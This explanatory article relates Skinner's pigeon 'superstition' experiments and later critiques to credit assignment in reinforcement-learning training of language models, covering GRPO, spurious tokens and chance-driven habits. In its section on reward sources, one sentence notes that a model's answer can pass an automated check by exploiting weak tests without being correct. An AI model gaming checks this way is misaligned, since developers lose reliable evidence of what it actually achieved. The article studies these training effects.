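# Superstitious credit assignment in reinforcement learning agents and how to extinguish it

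## What superstition, credit assignment and extinction mean

In the study of learning, a superstition is a behaviour strengthened by a reward it did not help to produce. The usage goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, which described hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, regardless of what the birds did. Most of them developed an odd, persistent routine. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner.

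Computer programs that learn from reward can be in a similar position. Developers train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, partly by scoring what they write and adjusting them to make high-scoring text more likely. The score usually comes long after most of the choices that might have earned it. Do trained agents therefore acquire false habits in the way Skinner thought his pigeons did? If so, can further training remove such a habit permanently, or does it only keep the habit from showing?

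### Contingency and contiguity

Whether a habit is false depends on a comparison between acting and not acting. The contingency between an action and a reward is the amount by which the action changes the chance of reward:

ΔP = P(reward given the action) − P(reward without the action)

*Context and Time in Causal Learning* likens ΔP to a one-way correlation coefficient, from action to outcome. At +1, the reward always comes with the action and never without it. At −1, the action reliably prevents the reward, and at 0, it makes no difference.

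Suppose an observer divides one pigeon's session into 100 short intervals and records whether the bird turned and whether food came in each one. The counts are invented.

| | Food came | No food came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird turned | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Bird did not turn | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Food came in 8 of the 40 intervals with a turn and in 12 of the 60 without one, so ΔP = 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. The intervals without a turn matter as much as those with one. If those 12 feedings had never happened, the same eight turns followed by food would have given a contingency of 0.20. In a procedure called contingency degradation, experimenters keep rewarding an action at its old rate but also deliver rewards that don't depend on it, which lowers the contingency. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* applies this procedure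 to people.

Contiguity, unlike contingency, is closeness in time between an action and a reward, whether or not one causes the other. The pigeon in the table turned and then ate eight times, each time with excellent contiguity, but the contingency was zero. A gardener who sows in March and picks in July has the opposite combination, high contingency and very poor contiguity. *Information, certainty, and learning* lists both among the properties known to help conditioning, which is partly why they are easy to confuse. Skinner's own wording does not separate them. When he called a reward contingent on a response, he might have meant only that it came afterwards. In the sense defined above, his clock delivered noncontingent reward, which is reward given regardless of what the learner does.

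A learner also has to estimate the contingency from its own experience, and its behaviour determines how often it sees what happens with and without the action. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* describes someone who acts on 18 of 20 occasions, which leaves only two to show what happens without the action. If reward comes 20% of the time regardless of the action, there is a 64% chance that neither of those two occasions is rewarded. The action will then probably seem to be the only thing that produces reward.

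### Reinforcement learning and the problem of credit

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat measures the temperature of a room, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings. Over many attempts, the thermostat shifts probability towards the actions that reward tends to follow.

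Even here, the reward comes late. A heater that starts at 11:50 may make the room comfortable at noon, while the switch at 11:59 had nothing to do with it. Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions a reward should strengthen. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explicitly treats this as the causal problem of identifying which actions were responsible for the result. However, the agent observes only the order of events.

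Animal psychologists have long studied the same problem under the same name. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* describes cues, responses and the surroundings as competing for credit for a reward. When reward comes at the same rate with and without a cue, the surroundings get the credit, which is correct because the contingency between cue and reward is zero. By Skinner's account, his pigeons wrongly credited their own responses.

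People also assign some credit wrongly, even when they know how their choices lead to rewards. Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, showed volunteers a stream of shapes, each of which they could select at a small cost. If a selection earned a reward, it arrived exactly three seconds later, and the volunteers had practised with this delay. Other rewards, shown in a different colour, came at random, and the volunteers were told to ignore them. They mostly credited the choice they had made three seconds before a reward. But they also became more likely to repeat a choice made in the last second and a half before a reward, which they knew could not have caused it. A reward for one shape also sometimes made them more likely to select a different shape that they had been choosing often.

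For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. The situation at each step is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the policy is a neural network that gives every possible next token a probability. The reward is often a single number at the end, which is the only feedback on all the tokens before it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of a single response at about 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic and 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Much of that is chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Agents that browse the web or repair software routinely use between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens.

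### How reward changes a policy

Most of the methods in use share one basic step, the policy-gradient update. In Lambert's form, lightly simplified, it reads:

Δθ ∝ A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ is the change the update makes to them. π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t in situation s_t. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A_t is the advantage, which is how much better the attempt scored than some baseline. According to *DRACO* (2026), a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves it alone.

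This formula contains no test of whether the action produced the reward. Information about cause and effect can enter the update only through the advantage, and the baseline supplies some of it. If reward comes at the same rate whatever the agent does, subtracting the average reward leaves positive and negative advantages that cancel out in the long run. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* draws a parallel with animal learning, where free rewards raise the reward the learner expects in that setting, so a reward that follows the target response is less surprising and teaches less. The advantages cancel only on average, though, so any single update still shifts the policy.

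Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of computing the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer i gets a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Take eight answers to one sum, four correct with a reward of 1 and four wrong with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

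GRPO then gives every token of an answer that answer's advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from the policy gradient and shows that when one good step in the middle earns the reward, the update reinforces the preamble and the filler just as much. Suppose the phrase "let me double-check" appears in three of the four correct answers and one of the four wrong ones, but has no effect on correctness. Its tokens receive +1 three times and −1 once, so the net effect is to reinforce the phrase even though it did not help. Such coincidences should even out over enough groups, but a training run has a limited number of groups, and each update changes what the model writes in the next one.

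Food delivered on a clock can shape a pigeon's behavior, but under this formula a GRPO-trained model learns nothing from a reward that every answer gets equally. If all eight answers get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. Mishra and colleagues make this point about prompts that are too easy or too hard, but it applies equally to free reward. Noncontingent reward can affect training only if some answers in the group get it and others don't.

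Some methods spread credit less evenly. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the eventual reward at each token, so the advantage can differ between tokens. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that were designed mainly to improve credit assignment.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. For grade-school arithmetic, the *Tulu 3* checker extracted the final number from the answer and compared it with the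 known solution. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned none. RLVR removes the errors of a learned reward model, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an answer can still pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests of a computer program. A checker that reads only the final number also doesn't evaluate the reasoning before it, even though all of that reasoning shares in the reward.

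### Superstition, faulty reward and misleading cue

People use "superstition" loosely for almost any pointless habit in a trained model. Such habits can have at least three different causes, which require different remedies.

In superstition in the strict sense, the behaviour never affected the reward. For example, a model might learn arithmetic with an accurate checker, and many of its correct answers early in the run might happen to open with "Good question". The updates would strengthen the opening along with the rest of the answer, and the finished model would open its answers to everyone with "Good question", even though deleting the phrase would not have changed any score. In the purest laboratory version, the reward is only noise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as a fair coin flip that is independent of both the prompt and the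 answer.

With a faulty reward, the behaviour really did increase the reward. Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant against a reward model that, unknown to the company, gives a higher score to any reply containing an apology. The assistant learns to apologise even for things like the weather. To a customer this looks as senseless as "Good question", but apologies did raise the score, so the credit assignment was correct and the error was in the reward the company chose.

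A misleading cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. It involves neither an idle behaviour nor a bad reward. Suppose an editor's quirk makes "none of the above" the right answer to every five-option question in a practice set. A model trained on the set learns to pick that option whenever a question has five options. Its answers in training are right and deserve their reward, but the habit fails on another editor's exam, where the number of options doesn't predict the answer.

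Measuring the contingency under more than one condition distinguishes these cases. The table shows the result expected from each case in its simplest form.

| | Training reward, training prompts | What the designers wanted, training prompts | What the designers wanted, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstition proper | zero | zero | zero |
| Faulty reward | positive | zero or negative | zero or negative |
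| Misleading cue | positive | positive | zero or negative |

Real habits can mix the three. For example, a reward model may give slightly higher scores to a phrase that chance had already made common. Noisy labels make the three even harder to tell apart. *DeepSeekMath* points out that about a fifth of the labels in a well-known set of human judgements on mathematical reasoning are wrong, even though trained annotators produced them. Random errors of this kind act like noncontingent reward, while errors that favour a particular style amount to a faulty reward.

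Measuring the contingency requires an intervention. In the clean version Zhang describes, the experimenter restores the exact situation before an action, has the agent take that action in one copy and an alternative in another, and compares the average rewards. Records of past behaviour may not be enough. Suppose an agent presses a left-hand button whenever a hidden light is on and a right-hand one whenever it is off, and is always rewarded. The record is equally consistent with either button being the better one overall. Zhang proves that in a case like this, no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can recover even the sign of the credit.

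### Extinction

Extinction is the ending of reward for a behaviour, and also the decline in the behaviour that follows. The decline has two possible explanations. In erasure the old learning is gone. In suppression it remains, but something newer keeps it from expression. Both look the same while the behaviour is absent, so researchers look for conditions under which it comes back:

- Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished behaviour after time has passed, without new reward.
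- Renewal is its return when the setting changes from the one where extinction took place.
- Reinstatement, in the usage of *The computational nature of memory modification*, is its return after the learner meets the reward again by itself.
- Resurgence, as Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, define it, is its return when conditions worsen for a behaviour that had replaced it.
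- Savings are faster relearning of something that seemed lost than of something never learned.

The term "extinction" needs care when applied to trained models. An experimenter can start extinction in a pigeon by withholding food. Under GRPO, switching off the reward gives every answer a score of zero and therefore no advantage, so the reward no longer changes the policy and the habit stays. Under PPO, the second network would keep predicting reward for a while, and until its predictions adjusted, updates would make whatever the model wrote less likely, whether or not it showed the habit. To remove one particular habit, a developer usually has to score answers that show it below answers that don't. An animal trainer would call this rewarding the alternative, which is a stronger treatment than extinction in the strict sense.

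## The view that accidental rewards create false habits

Skinner thought that a reward strengthens whatever the learner happens to be doing just before it arrives, even without evidence that the behaviour made any difference. Food delivered on a timer, regardless of what the learner does, should therefore make a habit of any behaviour that happens to come just before it.

### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner kept eight pigeons hungry by holding each at 75% of its well-fed weight. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at a time. In the basic procedure, this happened every 15 seconds. Six of the birds developed routines so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned in circles, one thrust its head into a corner, one tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung their heads and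 bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The birds typically repeated the movement five or six times between feedings, almost always in the same part of the cage. None of these movements had been noticeable before the regular feedings began.

Skinner explained the routines by a feedback loop. A bird happens to be making some movement when the hopper appears, so it tends to repeat that movement. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird will probably be making the same movement again, which strengthens the habit further. Unrewarded repetitions weaken the habit, so the loop needs short intervals between feedings. Fifteen seconds worked very well and a minute much less well. Skinner reasoned that two seconds after a feeding, a bird is nearly always near the hopper and doing one of a few things, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere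 in the cage, so successive feedings are less likely to coincide with the same movement. He added that a longer interval leaves time for more unrewarded repetitions. Once a habit had formed, however, it survived longer gaps. Skinner stretched the interval to two minutes for one bird and saw no weakening.

Another bird, fed once a minute for many hours, began with a sharp turn of the head to the left. The movement grew until the whole body turned, and finally became a hop from the right foot to the left. Food came regardless of the movement's form, so nothing kept the movement from changing.

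The hop was vigorous enough for Skinner to record mechanically, and he used it to study extinction. He switched off the clock, and the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. After 20 minutes with practically no hops, he restarted the clock at one feeding a minute. The first feeding had a slight effect and the second a larger one, and the rate of hopping then rose smoothly to its old level. Skinner extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the clock again. This time the bird developed a different habit, walking around the cage, and never resumed hopping.

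The first return suggests that 10,000 unrewarded hops had not erased the habit. But the food could have brought the habit back either by reinstating the old learning or by accidentally rewarding a bird that still hopped now and then. Skinner also didn't report how quickly the bird first learned to hop, so there is no way to measure savings. The record covers only one bird, and it is the only quantitative data in Skinner's paper, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*.

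The evidence that coincidence caused the habits is even weaker. Checking it would require a record of what each bird was doing at its first few feedings, which the paper doesn't include. Skinner also conceded that the clock was not perfectly neutral. Pigeons behave fairly uniformly after eating, so feeding them every 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever they commonly do 15 seconds after a meal.

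### Superstition about a light

In 1957 W. H. Morse and Skinner extended the idea from movements to signals. Cuellar (1972) describes their procedure in *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*. A pigeon pecked an orange disc for food, which became available at irregular intervals averaging 30 minutes. Once an hour the disc turned blue for four minutes, regardless of when food was available. Yet the pigeons came to peck at a different rate when the disc was blue, in some cases much more slowly and in others consistently faster than usual.

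Morse and Skinner again blamed coincidence. If a few rewards happened to arrive during the blue light, the bird would peck faster while it was on, which they called a "positive sensory superstition" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*). If rewards happened to be scarce then, the result would be "a sort of negative sensory superstition" (from a second extract, posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation in 2024). The blue light was on for four minutes an hour and a reward came every half hour, so a bird would earn a reward under the light once every seven and a half hours on average. With rewards that rare, two birds could easily have opposite experiences of the light for days.

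Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons, a red light lasting 30 seconds or a minute, and food available about once a minute. Each bird pecked faster during the light at some times and more slowly at others. The direction of the effect was quite stable in one bird but kept switching in the other. Such reversals would be expected if the effect came from a run of luck that later changed. But Cuellar attributed only the faster pecking to chance clusters of food. He thought the slower pecking began as an ordinary reaction to an unfamiliar light, and that accidental rewards then maintained it.

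Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise a different objection. A lit disc that comes before food can make a pigeon peck even when pecking earns nothing, because the bird comes to treat the light as a sign of food. Coincidence could still have created this association between light and food, but no reward would have strengthened a response. Language models can also learn to react to irrelevant signals. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that made needless web searches when a prompt contained a meaningless tag. That tag was a misleading cue, though, because it had reliably accompanied search tasks in training.

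### The feedback loop in numbers

A small model shows what the loop can do with no help from the environment. A learner has two actions, A and B, and gets the same reward every time, whichever it performs. It performs A with probability p. After each trial it makes the action it has just performed more likely, by a fraction a of the remaining distance to certainty:

- After A, p becomes p + a(1 − p).
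- After B, p becomes p − ap.

Let p start at 0.5 and a be 0.2. If the learner happens to choose A first, p rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it chooses A again, p rises to 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68. Two arbitrary choices have given the learner a clear preference for A, which makes a third choice of A more likely than the second was.

On average, however, nothing has happened. The learner chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in p is

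p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ap = 0

A thousand such learners would together keep choosing A about half the time. But each learner's p keeps moving, because every trial shifts it by a fixed fraction of its distance from 0 or 1. The steps shrink to nothing only at 0 and 1, so each run eventually locks on one action. Since the average of p across runs never changes, the share of runs that end at 1 equals the starting value of p. Half the learners that start at 0.5 lock on A, as do nine-tenths of those that start at 0.9.

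Locking is also fast. The average of p(1 − p), which measures how undecided the learners are, shrinks by a fraction a² per trial. With a = 0.2, it shrinks by 4% per trial, so less than 2% of the original indecision is left after 100 trials. About one run in ten never performs the other action. A smaller a slows locking (a tenth of the step size takes about a hundred times as long) but doesn't change the final outcome.

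The model fits pigeons only up to a point. Suppose an experimenter trains a bird to peck a key for food, then delivers the food at the same intervals whether it pecks or not. Pecking starts with a p close to 1, so nearly every bird should keep pecking. Some did. Cuellar's review describes a pigeon that had earned food by pecking at 11-second intervals and then received it free every 11 seconds. Its pecking slowed only slightly over 21 daily sessions. The review also cites experiments in which three earned rewards, or even one, were enough to start a superstitious peck. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez, looking at this line of research half a century later, found that pecking often fell to near zero once the food became free. In one set of experiments, this happened even though the free food came at the same intervals as the earned food had, from 5 to 240 seconds. A defender of Skinner can reply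 that the food accidentally strengthened some other movement instead. Ingvarsson and Fernandez do not think this can explain every such decline, and the model supports their doubt, because another movement should rarely displace a habit that starts near certainty. The model does ignore the effort of pecking, but if that effort explains the decline, accidental reward was too weak to outweigh even a small effort.

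### The same loop in trained models

Reinforcement learning agents can get caught in the loop too. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that, under a policy-gradient method that scales every update to a standard length, each available action has some chance of being chosen forever, even if another action gives a higher reward. Without this scaling, the agent locks onto an action more slowly and less permanently, because a neural network adjusts the scores that determine the action probabilities, and ordinary updates to those scores shrink as the policy nears certainty.

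A baseline removes the simplest form of the loop. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) compares several ways of computing the update when a model answers a question three times and each answer earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority. When all three answers agree, REINFORCE, the plainest policy-gradient method, makes the shared answer more likely, as the learner above did with A. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which leaves zero, so the policy doesn't change.

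But few real prompts are that easy, and once some answers fail, the loop can reappear among the ones that succeed. Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or geometry. In a group of eight answers, three are correct by algebra, one is correct by geometry, and four are wrong. Each correct answer has the same positive advantage, so algebra is reinforced three times and geometry once. Algebra will then probably be more common in the next group.

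*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation of this situation with three equally correct tokens. GRPO converged on one of them even when all three began with the same probability. An uneven start made the collapse faster and its outcome more predictable. The model's overall chance of being correct stayed high throughout, so a developer could not have detected the collapse from its score. Once a token became too rare to be sampled, it received almost no updates and could not recover.

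Two other analyses trace this to sampling luck. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO is neutral between correct answers on average, but random differences between batches shift the policy until it settles on one or a few of them. These shifts are proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likens the process to genetic drift, in which a gene that doesn't affect survival can spread through a small population by chance. The drift occurs even when every reward is accurate, because a finite group of answers is only a sample of what the model might have written. By contrast, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* finds that GRPO actively widens an early lead. Either way, runs that start identical can end up with different preferences that the rewards did not specify.

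These preferences are superstitious only in a limited sense. The algebra helped produce the reward, but choosing it over geometry made no difference. Filler is a purer case because it contributes nothing to the reward, but it also appears in wrong answers, and training on those answers makes it less likely.

### How chance pairings cancel

Accidental rewards for a useless phrase mostly cancel out over many groups of answers. Suppose that the phrase appears at random in half of a model's answers, and that four of the eight answers in every group are correct. The phrase gets +1 credit for each correct answer it appears in and −1 for each wrong one. In a single group, it appears about four times and the typical imbalance is about 1.4 credits, or 35% of appearances. Over 128 groups, the imbalance grows to about 16 credits, but the phrase has appeared about 512 times, so the imbalance is only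 3%. A phrase that really helped would keep its percentage advantage however many groups the developer added.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, looked for this effect in real training runs. They measured the probability of every token before and after individual GRPO updates. Nearly half the tokens became less likely despite being in a correct answer, or more likely despite being in a wrong one. The share of tokens that gained probability was about the same in correct and wrong answers. When the researchers trained on correct answers alone, this pattern largely disappeared.

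The reason is that tokens share parameters. An update that makes a word more likely in one answer also makes it more likely in similar places elsewhere, and the change in any one token's probability is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, each weighted by its own advantage. Cheng and colleagues found that the influence is strong mainly between two occurrences of the same token, both of which the model had considered unlikely. Part of its strength is given by

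(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities the model gave to the two occurrences. For two occurrences at 20% this is 0.64, and for two at 95% it is 0.0025. A word that appears equally often in correct and wrong answers therefore gets opposing pushes that cancel, while a word more typical of correct answers keeps a net gain. A single score for the whole answer thus ends up crediting some tokens more than others.

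Two further results support this explanation. Training on correct answers alone mostly strengthened formatting and stock phrases, whereas full GRPO shifted the gains towards words that carry reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also had the model complete the same answer many times with and without a given token, to estimate how much the token raised the chance of success. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher estimated value than those it had made less likely, even among tokens from wrong answers. This difference grew as the researchers increased the batch size from 16 to 96 and the answers per prompt from one to eight.

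Cancellation fails when nearly all answers in a batch are correct or nearly all are wrong. The difference in value then shrinks and can even turn negative, in which case training favours the less useful tokens. Common software adds to the problem by splitting groups at random, which can put a correct answer and its wrong counterpart in separate updates. Cheng and colleagues kept each group together and waited for a reasonable mix of right and wrong answers before updating. Scores rose for all three models they trained, most of all for one whose ordinary training had collapsed. These experiments used only mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. They show that useful tokens gain on average, but particular useless tokens may still gain as well.

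### Rare tokens and credit within an answer

An accidental reward could reinforce a very rare token. If the token appears only once in a batch, in an answer that happens to be correct, no wrong answer contains it to offset the reward. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, call such tokens spurious tokens. In one of their examples, the model wrote "Here is a Python calculation", although it had given "calculation" a probability of 0.02%, compared with 52% for "program" and 31% for "code". The answer was correct, so the word was rewarded along with the rest of it.

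Such a token also gets an unusually large update. For a given advantage, the squared size of the update to the model's scores is proportional to

1 − 2π + Σπₙ²

where π is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over every token the model could have chosen. Imagine a position where one word has a probability of 90% and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others. Choosing the expected word gives about 0.01, and choosing one of the others gives about 1.81, an update more than 13 times as large. Averages in a real run were much closer together. The updates for spurious tokens were about 17% larger than those for tokens that the model had found likely in positions where it was unsure what to write.

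Liu and colleagues' remedy is to skip the update whenever a token in a correct answer had a very low probability at a point where the model's prediction was fairly certain. This skips only about one token in 10,000, yet kept training stable and beat GRPO at all three model sizes they tried. The rule has to be narrow. When they raised the probability cutoff from 0.2% to 20%, the smallest model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 17.4% to 7.2%, presumably because many unlikely tokens are necessary steps in the reasoning.

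These gains show that the skipped updates were harmful, but not that every skipped token was useless. Liu and colleagues selected the tokens by probability and did not rerun each answer without them. Digits and the word "Wait" were among the most common, and "Wait" may sometimes introduce a real correction. The harm was also unstable training, which is quite unlike a pigeon's steady ritual.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts the chain of thought into segments and divides the reward among them. At each cut, the model computes the probability of the known correct answer and a reference solution, given the text so far. A segment's share of the credit depends on how much it raised those probabilities, so filler that leaves them unchanged should earn almost nothing. Credit is therefore based on an estimate of each segment's contribution rather than its closeness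 to the reward. The estimate can be wrong when a problem has several good solutions, because a sound step in geometry may do little to make a reference solution in algebra more likely. The method also requires a reference solution, and training with it took 1.5 to 2 times as much computing as training without it.

The table gives average scores on sets of mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The sets and test conditions differ between studies, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

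| Change to training | Model | GRPO | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-balanced batches (Cheng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| Skipping spurious tokens (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | 30.5 | 38.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 60.7 | 64.4 |
| Credit by segment (Ielanskyi and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B Instruct | 72.2 | 74.5 |

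All three changes raised the average score, as we would expect if ordinary GRPO gives some credit to the wrong tokens. But none of the three studies counted superstitious habits before and after the change, so the better scores could also come from steadier training in general.

### Different birds, different habits

If accidental rewards create false habits, pigeons in identical cages should develop different rituals, and so should copies of one program trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance choices. Skinner saw the variety among his birds as evidence for his explanation, which he never withdrew. In a late essay, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times, and that a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds soon shows a ritual of "unpredictable topography",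 meaning that nobody can predict its form.

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes a software parallel in a video game where a player can give coins to a banker and get more back later. Five agents trained from different seeds all learned to pay the same banker, run to the far right of the board, wait in a corner, and run back when the banker returned. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom one, apparently by chance. Running to a corner had no effect on the payout, and an agent that stayed beside the banker could have reinvested sooner. But the run took about as long as the banker did, so the agent reached the corner shortly before the reward arrived. The length of the delay and the size of the board explain why all five ran to the far side, and the run may have helped them keep time.

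Animals and people also develop their own routines while they wait for a reward. Cuellar's review describes experiments in which subjects earned a reward only if they let some time pass between responses. One rat nibbled its tail in a fixed way while it waited, and human volunteers pressed extra buttons that did nothing. In one of these studies, the routine differed from animal to animal.

Fully free rewards produce such habits less reliably. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which 20 students sat in front of three levers and received rewards regardless of what they did. Only three developed a consistent superstition. Pigeons' rituals may also be less individual than they seemed. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) recount that J. E. R. Staddon and V. L. Simmelhag found that birds fed at timed intervals came to share one habit, pecking at the wall around the food hopper just before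 the food arrived.

A shared habit does not rule out accidental reward. In the two-action model, learners that start with a 90% tendency towards A end up locked on A nine times out of ten through coincidence alone. A better test is whether early accidental rewards determine which habit forms. If food happens to arrive while a bird is turning left, that bird should be more likely than its neighbours to form a habit of turning left, and an experimenter who times the first few feedings should be able to choose which habit a bird forms.

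## The view that reward strengthens what the learner already tended to do

This rival account holds that a hungry pigeon already has a set of behaviors that pigeons show around food. Frequent feeding brings these behaviors out, and coincidence with a feeding has little effect on which of them last. If a pigeon's ritual did come mostly from the pigeon in this way, an experimenter could not choose the ritual by timing a few feedings.

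### What pigeons do between feedings

Skinner watched his birds and described the movements that stood out. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Simmelhag did all the observing, using push buttons to sort the behaviour into 16 categories such as preening, turning and pecking the floor.

They compared three schedules. On the first, food came every 12 seconds regardless of what the bird did. On the second, food also came regardless of behaviour, but at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. On the third, the bird got food only by pecking a lit key once 12 seconds had passed since the previous feeding. Four pigeons spent between 72 and 137 daily sessions on the first two schedules, with 64 feedings in each session. Two of them then moved to the third schedule, and two other pigeons were placed only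 on that one.

Each bird given free food settled into a few short, rigid sequences. Soon after eating, it began what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, such as turning, flapping its wings or walking about with its beak against the ceiling. These varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, the bird switched to its terminal response, which usually continued until the food arrived. By the end of training on the 12-second schedule, all four birds pecked at the wall around the food hopper as their terminal response.

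Skinner's explanation doesn't fit the interim activities well, because they rarely happened close enough in time to the food to be rewarded by coincidence. Some of the rituals he described may have been interim activities too. Turning in circles was one in the later experiment, and Skinner didn't report when in the interval his birds turned.

The birds had also learned when to expect food. The irregular schedule included no gap between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would get no food until the 21st. One pigeon pecked less around 14 or 15 seconds, briefly turned in circles, and then went back to pecking. Its pecking followed the chance of food from second to second, although pecking had no effect on that chance. Requiring the birds to peck for food did not raise their rate of pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement mainly determined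 where a pigeon pecked.

### Why the first feedings were a poor guide

If coincidence with food strengthened behavior, the birds should have kept doing whatever they were doing at the first few feedings. Three of the four began by keeping their heads in the hopper, and this was what they were most often doing when food came. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, reports that one inexperienced bird spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food this way during its first seven sessions. Those sessions contained 448 feedings, so the bird must have had its head in the hopper at about 400 of them. In the eighth session it pecked the wall for the first time. None of the four birds gave up pecking once it had started, over a further 45 to 140 sessions.

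In the two-action model of Skinner's feedback loop, three learners that each started with a 90% tendency would all lose it only once in a thousand tries. The other two birds may have started with weaker tendencies, but such an abrupt change is also hard to explain by gradual, accidental strengthening.

Staddon and Simmelhag first considered explaining the pecking by stimulus substitution, an idea from Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. A signal that predicts food comes to evoke the same response as the food itself. Pigeons peck at grain, so the passage of time, which predicted food here, would come to evoke pecking too. But this did not explain why the birds pecked the wall, or why pigeons in another experiment had come to peck a key that signalled relief from electric shock.

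Staddon and Simmelhag therefore proposed a broader account, modelled on Darwin. Variation is everything that generates behaviour in a situation, including past experience, inborn reactions to food and responses to the surroundings. Selection is the effect of reward, which eliminates behaviours less closely tied to it than others. Free food arrives whatever the animal does, so it cannot select. They compared this to breeding white mice for 20 generations without choosing among them by colour, and wrote that it would be absurd to credit the whiteness of the last generation to "accidental selection".

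The analogy depends on starting with white mice. In a small population of white and brown mice, either colour can take over by chance, and some researchers see similar genetic drift in GRPO. The argument is therefore strong when one behaviour dominates from the start and weaker when several are about equally likely.

### Attempts to make coincidence work

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* reports nine experiments by Timberlake and Lucas, nearly all with four pigeons each. They used a cage about 80 centimetres square so that nearby walls would not restrict the birds. After eating, the pigeons typically circled away from the hopper, then returned to the wall that held it. There they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it with their feet and swung or bobbed their heads. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions but did not include pecking.

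| | Skinner | Staddon and Simmelhag | Timberlake and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, as share of well-fed weight | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Usual time between free feedings | 15 seconds | 12 seconds, or 8 on average | 15 seconds |
| Access to food each time | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Sessions on free food | not reported | 72 to 137 | usually 20 |
| Behaviour just before food | different in most birds | pecking the hopper wall | stepping, bumping and bobbing at the hopper wall |

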